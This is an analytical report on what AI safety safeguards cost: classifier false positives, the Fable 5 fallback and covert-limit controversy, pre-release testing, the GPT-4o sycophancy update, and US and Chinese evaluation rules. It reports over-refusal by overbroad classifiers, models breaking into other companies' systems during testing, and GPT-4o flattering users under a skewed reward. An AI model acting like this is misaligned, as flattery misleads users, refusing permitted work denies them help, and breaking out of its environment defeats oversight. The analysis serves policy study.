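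In the controlled experiment, the new version did slightly worse in one area, giving more unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues believe these failures were mostly minor. The reward formula may be partly responsible, because an answer with a slight violation ($s = 0.7$) and full help ($h = 1$) would earn 0.7, more than the safe general explanation in the example above.

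OpenAI ran the tests itself, but their design makes them about as good as any evidence in this field. They show that a developer can make a safeguard less annoying without making it less safe. They don't show the total drawbacks of safety training, because both versions had some safety training.

### What a classifier costs

Many developers supplement the model's training with a *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and flags those that look dangerous. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of what to allow, such as a recipe for mustard, and what to block, such as a recipe for mustard gas.

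Such a system uses computing power and produces *false positives*, harmless requests that it blocks by mistake. Anthropic's first prototype did so badly on both that the company doubted it was practical. The improved version in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the computing power used and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In the 5,000 conversations Anthropic checked, that is about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance.

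A year later, the drawbacks had almost disappeared. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that adds about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use. A service that needs 1,000 chips without classifiers would need about 1,237 with the first system and about 1,010 with the second.

Most of the saving in compute comes from checking in two stages. The first check screens every conversation using little extra compute, because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. Only suspicious conversations go to a larger, more accurate classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because its false alarms trigger the second check rather than a refusal. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper behind the system, it needs one-fortieth of the compute of the team's original single-stage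 design.

Anthropic made these measurements itself, on classifiers aimed mainly at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Few customers ask about anything close to those subjects. A classifier covering all of biology or computer security would block far more harmless work, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June 2026.

### Why rare dangers cause many false alarms

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests when harmful ones are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and its classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests and at most 10 harmful ones, so at most about one in a thousand blocked requests would be harmful.

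In general, if a share $p$ of requests is harmful, the classifier catches a share $t$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then the number of harmless requests blocked for each harmful one stopped is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{t\,p}.$$

The ratio stays large even when $f$ is small, because $p$ is tiny and is in the denominator. The next table shows the same million requests at different false positive rates, assuming that the classifier catches all 10 harmful ones. Anthropic reported the second and fourth rates for its two generations of classifiers.

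| Share of harmless requests flagged | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked per harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 380 |
| 0.15% | about 1,500 | 150 |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 50 |

The 0.15% row shows the false positive rate after an 85% cut from the original 1%. That cut lets through about 8,500 more harmless requests, but the classifier still blocks 150 harmless requests for each harmful one. For at least half of the requests it blocks to be harmful, it could block no more than 10 harmless requests in the million.

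Whether the blocking is worthwhile depends on more than this arithmetic. If each false positive wastes a minute, 10,000 of them waste about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one person's work. Blocking is worth that if one of the 10 harmful requests would have led to a serious attack, but not if all 10 users could have found the same information in a library. The harm to legitimate users also depends on what they get instead of the blocked answer. A refusal may stop their work entirely, while an answer from a slightly weaker model may make little difference.

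### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic relied on weaker answers of this kind when it put its most capable class of model on general sale. In April 2026 it had given Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. The selected organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards.

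Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at *distillation*, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

That average combines users who were affected very differently. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 because it no longer trusted a narrow filter on questions about bioweapons. A biologist paying for Fable 5 was therefore mostly using Opus 4.8, while an accountant might never see a fallback. In computer security, the classifiers similarly covered tasks that attackers perform, such as finding vulnerabilities, even though defenders perform them every day.

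For the typical customer, the product was still the best available. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, found no independent evaluations of Mythos 5 but cited one for Fable 5.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8, even with the fallback switched on.

The safeguards burdened Anthropic in other ways too. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and admitted that this policy had "real costs for us with customers".

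Complaints began at once. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product head, had told Fortune that the safeguards might block some harmless requests at first (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). Silicon Canals reported that when asked what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes disease), Fable 5 handed the question to the older model instead of answering it. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Within three days, Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

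### The safeguard that users couldn't see

The angriest protest was over a restriction that Anthropic estimated affected about 0.03% of traffic. Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document about its safety, disclosed that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI and that users would not be told.

Goldman (2026) collected the reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

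Anthropic apologised the day after launch and said it would make the restriction visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A visible notice lets users complain about mistakes. Without one, they will probably blame the model for a poor answer, so nobody outside the company can estimate how often the safeguard is wrong.

### Eighteen days under export controls

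On the evening of June 12, three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

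The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor, and that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic objected that the order lacked a transparent legal process and that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it did not oppose the government having the power to block models in principle. Axios' *Anthropic says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that two days before the order, Dario Amodei had called for the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards.

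Many security professionals also wanted the models back. Dozens of them signed an open letter arguing that the restrictions would slow down the people who repair software before criminals can attack it. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla, for example, had used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it then fixed in a single version of Firefox. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity who advised two presidents, told Stokel-Walker that banks and other critical infrastructure should be scanning their own systems with the best AI available. Swire also suspected that the administration had wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models, and had used export controls because they were the available legal tool.

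However, most defenders lost less than the Mozilla example suggests. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said the order left access to its other models unchanged. Ordinary Fable 5 customers couldn't have done the same work anyway, because the classifiers sent such requests to Opus 4.8. The selected organisations that had moved to Mythos 5 lost a security tool, while everyone else mainly lost a better general-purpose model.

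On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that this followed a Commerce Department review. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a stricter classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the new classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Coding is one of the main reasons customers buy the model, so even a small increase could affect many of them.

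Anthropic says the false positives are a deliberate "safety margin". The classifier blocks requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones, so someone who gets slightly past it will usually reach only harmless material. The company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got into the margin but not past it.

The order is the only plausible explanation for Fable 5's outage, which began within hours of the letter and ended the day after the controls did. The order also led directly to the stricter classifier. How much it improved safety is much less certain. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that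 tests AI models, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that strong, the improvement was probably small. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to present the episode this way, and the government has not argued its side in as much detail.

### The August rewrite

The biology safeguards took longer to improve. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier should block, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms and help students. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an older model, by then Claude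 Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists and drug developers couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their research.

The 85% refers to fallbacks, not to measured mistakes. Most of the fallbacks that disappeared were probably mistakes, since hardly anyone who asks about a blood test is planning an attack. But many of the remaining fallbacks probably affect harmless users too. When the classifier diverts a question from a virologist working on a vaccine, the virologist loses the answer, but Anthropic doesn't count a false positive because the classifier is supposed to catch dual-use research.

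Outside reports offer better evidence that the over-blocking annoyed users than that the rewrite improved things. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task. After the rewrite, one observer joked that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made.

### Did the safeguards hold the model back or let it out?

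Anthropic defends the safeguards by saying that it would not have released the model generally without them. It knew in June that the biology classifier was far too broad, but says that waiting for a better one would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, calls the safeguards overeager but points out that nobody had to use Fable 5, since Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before. The launch gave most customers a better model and left even the biologist no worse off than before.

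Critics compare Fable 5 to the same model without filters. By that standard, biologists and security researchers lost a lot, and so did a programmer whose ordinary debugging request went to Opus 4.8.

The right comparison depends on what Anthropic would have done without the safeguards. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April from customers who wanted it, which supports its account. But danger may not have been its only reason. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as Fable 5, and in June Anthropic was so unsure of its computing capacity that it planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks. It might have struggled to serve the general public in April, with or without filters, so we can't attribute the whole two-month gap to safety.

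The defence also takes Anthropic's own policy as given. The safeguards made a general release possible only because the company had decided not to release such a model without them. A developer with no such policy could have sold an unfiltered model sooner and left the public to bear the risk. Whether Anthropic's customers were better off under the policy depends on how dangerous the unfiltered model was. The company's tests found that it could significantly help someone trying to make biological weapons. If that is correct, a few months of frustration for biologists was a minor harm by comparison, but outsiders cannot verify much of the evidence.

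### Fable 5.2 and the pause on new releases

Later versions still produced false positives, but fewer of them. Anthropic widened the cybersecurity safety margin again for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, yet it reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Better classifiers can therefore block fewer harmless requests, but the wider safety margin for a more capable model offsets part of that improvement.

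Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, at $8 per million *tokens* (word fragments) of input, down from $10 for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) repeats the argument that strong safeguards allow the company to offer the model to all users. It also describes a different remedy for false positives, which is to let organisations working in biomedical research or cybersecurity apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 through recently expanded verification programs.

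A classifier with no information about who is asking has to treat a virologist and a terrorist alike, and nearly all the people it flags as dangerous will be harmless. Verifying identities in advance reduces these false positives by removing many legitimate researchers from the group it screens. Researchers have to apply and wait, which is easier for an established laboratory than for a student or a hobbyist.

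On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until its misuse filters improve. In June, the company had released Fable 5 with filters it knew were too broad, because better ones would have taken weeks or months. The new pause is voluntary, so Anthropic's competitors don't have to wait.

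## Testing models before release

Classifiers catch dangerous requests once a model is on sale, but developers also test a model's safety before release to find faults earlier. This testing takes time as well as money, so it is a good place to check the complaint that safety requirements delay products.

Developers usually test models in two stages, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build frontier models. They first assess what the model can do, for example whether it could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Then they assess whether the safeguards would prevent that. Internal teams do both, and outsiders sometimes check their conclusions or add expertise.

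Companies also test whether a chatbot is pleasant and useful. In 2025 OpenAI tested each ChatGPT update with sets of questions on mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced staff then talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, and for its most powerful models OpenAI added red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system behave harmfully. Finally, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one (an A/B test).

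Outside testers include universities, private evaluation groups and governments. Britain's AI Security Institute has been building a large team of testers since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In the United States, CAISI does this work, focusing mainly on cybersecurity and biological weapons risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to submit models to it, according to ValueTheMarkets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, but no law requires them to.

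Testing has become harder as models have changed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots and just asked them questions. Models now use software and work on a task for hours, so testers have to build realistic environments for them, and models can reach systems outside those environments. By August 2026, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had each disclosed that a model broke into another company's systems during safety testing, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

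### From six months to a few days

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Two years later it was giving them days, sometimes less than a week. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) gives a similar account, but both articles rely on the same Financial Times report, so they count as one source.

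The shorter period doesn't prove that the testing got worse. Developers can automate many tests, and a model that closely resembles its predecessor needs fewer new ones. Releases had also become more frequent. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year, so six months of testing for each would have taken longer than the usual time between updates. But automation helps least with faults nobody has thought to test for, which people find by using the model for a while.

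No law required the six months of testing, so OpenAI was free to shorten it when competition increased, and it did. This suggests that long testing was expensive for the company. It also makes OpenAI's 2023 practice a poor guide to how a voluntary commitment will work under pressure.

By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were giving their strongest models for computer security to selected organisations first. These first customers find faults while everyone else waits, so testing is hard to separate from release, and testing time is hard to compare with earlier years. The clearest figure for 2026 comes from the US government, which asked for up to 30 days.

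### What outside testers found

Government testers have found faults that developers missed, as OpenAI and Anthropic both described in September 2025. CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, soon after its launch in July 2025, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report. Testers from the American and British institutes also found ways around early versions of Anthropic's classifiers. One was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards.

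These cases support the claim that testing improves products, since both companies had already done their own tests. But the companies chose which cases to publish, and a fault they fixed quickly reflects better on them than one they left unfixed.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, reports less encouraging results from a broader sample. It covers 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation groups published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models, and Casper and colleagues judged that 179 of these revealed a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard.

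That figure is an upper limit on how many findings companies ignored. A company may fix a fault without announcing it, or without crediting the people who found it, and it has good reasons to keep quiet about a security hole. The count also covers only published reports, and much of what government testers tell developers before a launch stays confidential. Still, outside testing can improve a product only if the developer acts on the results, and for most serious findings there is no public sign that the developer did so.

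### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's worst known testing failure involved a fault that its staff had partly noticed. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many asked it for personal advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, explains in unusual detail how the failure happened.

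During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several *reward signals*, which measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal made sense because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

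A simplified example shows how a small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose training combines a main signal and a user signal as

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{user}},$$

where $w$ is the weight on users' reactions. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With $w = 0.2$ the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With $w = 0.4$ the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. The switch happens at $w = 1/3$, and nothing in the formula gives warning that it is near. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's real system has more signals.)

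The update then passed most of its tests. It did well on the sets of test questions, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged it, but no test in the launch process measured flattery. The process also did not yet include research on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model.

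OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease, and it went with the test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was weak evidence here because people who like being flattered will favour a flattering model. It also relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions that had helped cause the fault.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then changed its rules for launches:

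- Faults of behaviour, including deception, invented facts and problems of personality, can now block a launch, even when they are hard to measure and the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for flattery are part of the launch process.
- Some updates may go first to volunteers who want to give detailed feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and lists their known limitations.

Before this, the tests that could stop a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI tracked invented facts and deception but generally didn't hold back a model because of them.

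Waiting would have had almost no downside in this case, because users would have kept the older version, which they got back a few days later. A test for flattery would probably have made the product better. More time alone might not have revealed the fault, because the existing tests measured other things.

The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Expert testers often feel that something is slightly off, and a company that stopped every launch for that reason would hold back some good updates too. OpenAI could also tolerate the mistake because it could withdraw the model within days. Withdrawal is a workable substitute for testing when faults appear quickly and the developer runs the model on its own computers, but it works poorly if anybody can download the model or if the first misuse might be a catastrophe.

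### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The US government's request for early access deals with faults of that second kind. Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), covers only models with advanced computer security abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days. The government and the developer jointly choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who also get the model early.

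The 30 days come before the release to those partners, not the public release. A developer that already planned to spend two months with selected partners would therefore give them access later, but would delay the public release only if it pushed back the whole schedule.

Trump had put off signing the 90-day draft on May 21, amid worries about competitors such as China. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) recounts that he said he disliked "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. When he signed the shorter version, the White House said that it was not overseeing all new models and that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes that statement and reports the reaction of Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who welcomed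 the voluntary approach but worried about the order's vague definition of the models it covers.

Others thought the order was too weak. Senator Josh Hawley wants Congress to pass a bill he introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal that would require reviews of advanced models. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, also called for a legal mandate, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

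The government began to influence releases before it had worked out the procedure. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late June, two weeks after the order that took Fable 5 off the market, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to have access approved customer by customer. By mid-July the government was deciding which companies got early access to the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the government gives approvals, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That month the White House also launched a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws that AI finds, as the June order had required.

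OpenAI probably staggered GPT-5.6's launch because of the request, but it might have limited access to some extent anyway, since it already restricted access to its cybersecurity model.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, and Semafor expected it to mirror evaluations already under way (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On August 4 they showed it to invited companies. The officials did not plan to publish it, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November the administration declined to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement between them, according to The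 Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Keeping the test itself secret is easy to defend, since publishing a test of hacking ability might help people evade it, but secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify. A company that wasn't invited can't estimate how long a review will take or decide sensibly whether to volunteer. Vinals Musquera and Brennen consider this kind of uncertainty worse than regulation, and it falls on smaller developers. Nolan reports that critics fear the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start.

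*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) goes further and calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The order says it does not authorise one, but a developer that had seen the government remove Fable 5 from the market in June might reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse a request a few weeks later.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. It proposes that research centres already working for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, also assess the models, and that the government publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. It acknowledges that another assessor would add time and expense.

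ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had no permanent leader, that its staff were reporting to the White House, and that it had stopped publishing its research. Outsiders therefore can't reliably say how many evaluations it has completed, how many days each one took, what it found, or whether the order led to any important repairs.

### What a 30-day wait costs

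We can at least estimate the cost of the wait. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported in November 2026 that AI *time horizons* are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes half the time. If a release waits $t$ months, the time horizon of the best models grows in the meantime by a factor of

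$$2^{t/3.6}.$$

Thirty days is 0.99 months, or about 0.27 of a doubling, so task length grows by a factor of about 1.2. If the best models could handle 20-hour tasks when the wait began, they could handle roughly 24-hour tasks when it ended. The table gives the same calculation for other periods.

| Wait | Share of a doubling | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.06 | 1.05 times |
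| 14 days | 0.13 | 1.09 times |
| 30 days | 0.27 | 1.2 times |
| 6 weeks | 0.38 | 1.3 times |
| 90 days | 0.82 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.67 | 3.2 times |

The draft's 90 days would have seriously disadvantaged a developer whose rivals didn't wait. A model tested for as long as GPT-4 was would now be more than a generation behind at release. Thirty days is still a disadvantage, but a modest one by comparison.

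Even that factor is probably too high for most releases, because testing overlaps with other work. While testers examine a model, the developer can prepare its servers, write documentation and set prices. If this work takes 20 of the 30 days, the review adds only 10 days and the factor falls to about 1.07. The order also sets 30 days as a maximum, and testers who work inside the company can start well before the model is finished. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such "embedded evaluators", who have roughly the access of an employee.

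The delay also doesn't build up from one model to the next. If every release waits 30 days and the developer keeps working on the next model during the review, customers stay 30 days behind where they would have been. Only rivals that refuse to wait or are based abroad gain on developers that comply.

A time horizon also doesn't measure a model's value to its users. METR's tasks are largely software work, and a company that uses a model to answer customers' emails may not notice a 1.2-fold difference. The calculation leaves out any benefit from the testing itself. Catching a fault like GPT-4o's could be worth more to users than getting the extra ability a month sooner.

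Banning a developer from using a new model internally delays development as well as release, because AI now helps to build the next AI. Dario Amodei's proposed "speed limit" is a ban of this kind, lasting perhaps 60 to 90 days for each much stronger model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated its effect using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. He estimated that if the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, which is longer than the waiting period. For the 14-day version that Anthropic is trying out, the estimated delays are two weeks and four weeks, if it stays in force throughout. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

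### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has also delayed a model at a much earlier stage. It moved pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text, from November 2026 to January 2027 for its next model. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) notes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Amodei may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

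Customers have lost nothing so far, because the models on sale are unaffected. But Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving model capabilities to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Moving these employees may slow the next product more than postponing pretraining to January does.

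Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The table above supports this, because the best models' time horizon would grow by about 30% in that time. Yet Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

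The two judgements are compatible because Amodei was describing Anthropic's position in the race, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run that starts in January can use better methods than one started in November and make up part of the lost time. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, which gives it some reason to find six weeks unimpressive, but Lifland rates the 14-day rule as more effective if Anthropic keeps to it.

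On these estimates, the delay could set Anthropic back several weeks against its rivals while postponing dangerous AI by days. Its value therefore depends mainly on what the company does with the time. Six weeks will have been worthwhile if better security stops someone from stealing the next model, but Anthropic will have given up part of its lead for very little if the safeguards in January are much the same as they were in November.

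## China's compulsory assessment before launch

China requires many AI services offered to the public to be assessed before launch, whereas American developers can refuse to submit a model for review. The requirement took effect on August 15, 2023, a month after seven central government departments issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law. The measures apply to services that provide generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. They don't cover research and development, or business tools that the public doesn't use directly.

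*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* would have required a security assessment before any public launch. The final rule requires one only for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, though that wording is broad enough to cover almost any popular chatbot.

A company that offers its own model to the public *files* the service with the national internet regulator. A company whose app calls a model that someone else has already filed *registers* the app with the regulator's local office, which is a lighter step.

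### The pass marks

In February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It defined what the assessment must contain, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a fuller national standard with the same pass marks, took effect on November 1, 2025. Under both texts, an answer counts as safe if it contains none of 31 defined risks, which range from inciting separatism to infringing copyright.

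| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | at least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | at least 90% safe |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | at least 95% refused |
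| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | at most 5% refused |

The last row limits how often a model may refuse harmless questions. These questions cover gender, age, occupation and health, as well as Chinese history and politics. Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless questions in XSTest, so it would have failed by a wide margin if the Chinese test used similar questions. However, XSTest's questions were designed to confuse models, and the Chinese test's questions don't have to be.

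With 300 questions, the limit allows 15 refusals. If a model's true refusal rate is $p$, its chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{15} \binom{300}{k} p^k (1-p)^{300-k}.$$

A model that refuses 3% of such questions passes about 98% of the time. At a 5% refusal rate, it passes 57% of the time, and at 7%, about 10% of the time. So models that refuse far too often reliably fail, but a borderline model can pass by luck, especially if the developer repeats the test with a new sample.

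The developer also has a lot of control over the result. Under the 2024 text, it can do the assessment itself or hire someone, and at least three responsible people must sign an in-house report. If the service misses a requirement, the developer can explain why in the report and give a plan for meeting it later. The 2025 standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. This is a sensible way to fix faults, but a model's score on questions it has trained on will overstate how safe it is on new ones. Monthly updates to the question banks reduce this problem but don't remove it.

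CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese AI policy, doubts that the stricter parts of the text from the Standardization Administration of China are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### One test for safety and censorship

Some of the requirements would be uncontroversial anywhere. Developers must tell users about a service's limitations, take complaints, let parents limit children's use, and let users keep their conversations out of training data. If that last control is a menu option, using it must take no more than four clicks. The 31 risks include discrimination, defamation, breaches of privacy and harm to someone's health.

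They also include inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image and undermining national unity. CSET judged that a 2024 draft of the standard dealt with some cybersecurity concerns but was mainly meant to stop AI systems from producing content the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET also translated a related Chinese draft standard on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, whose definition of safety covers both protecting people's physical safety and censoring criticism of Party rule.

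We therefore can't judge how safe a service is, in the ordinary sense, from its overall score. Suppose we count three of the 31 risks as plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each, which is 150 of 2,000, or 7.5%. But the minimums for all 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, and the developer can choose the subjects of the other 870. If it made all of those political, politics would account for 51% of the bank. A model that failed every political question and passed all the others would score 92.5% on a bank with the fewest political questions, which is a pass, and 49% on a bank with the most.

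The refusal test is harder to pass without censorship. Its 500 questions have to cover only the 17 risks under "socialist core values" and discrimination. At least 60 must concern the three political risks, so a model that answered all of those could refuse at most 88% of the questions, short of the 95% needed to pass. The test doesn't have to cover copyright, privacy or users' health, so the strictest pass mark for a model's behaviour applies to the risks the state cares about most.

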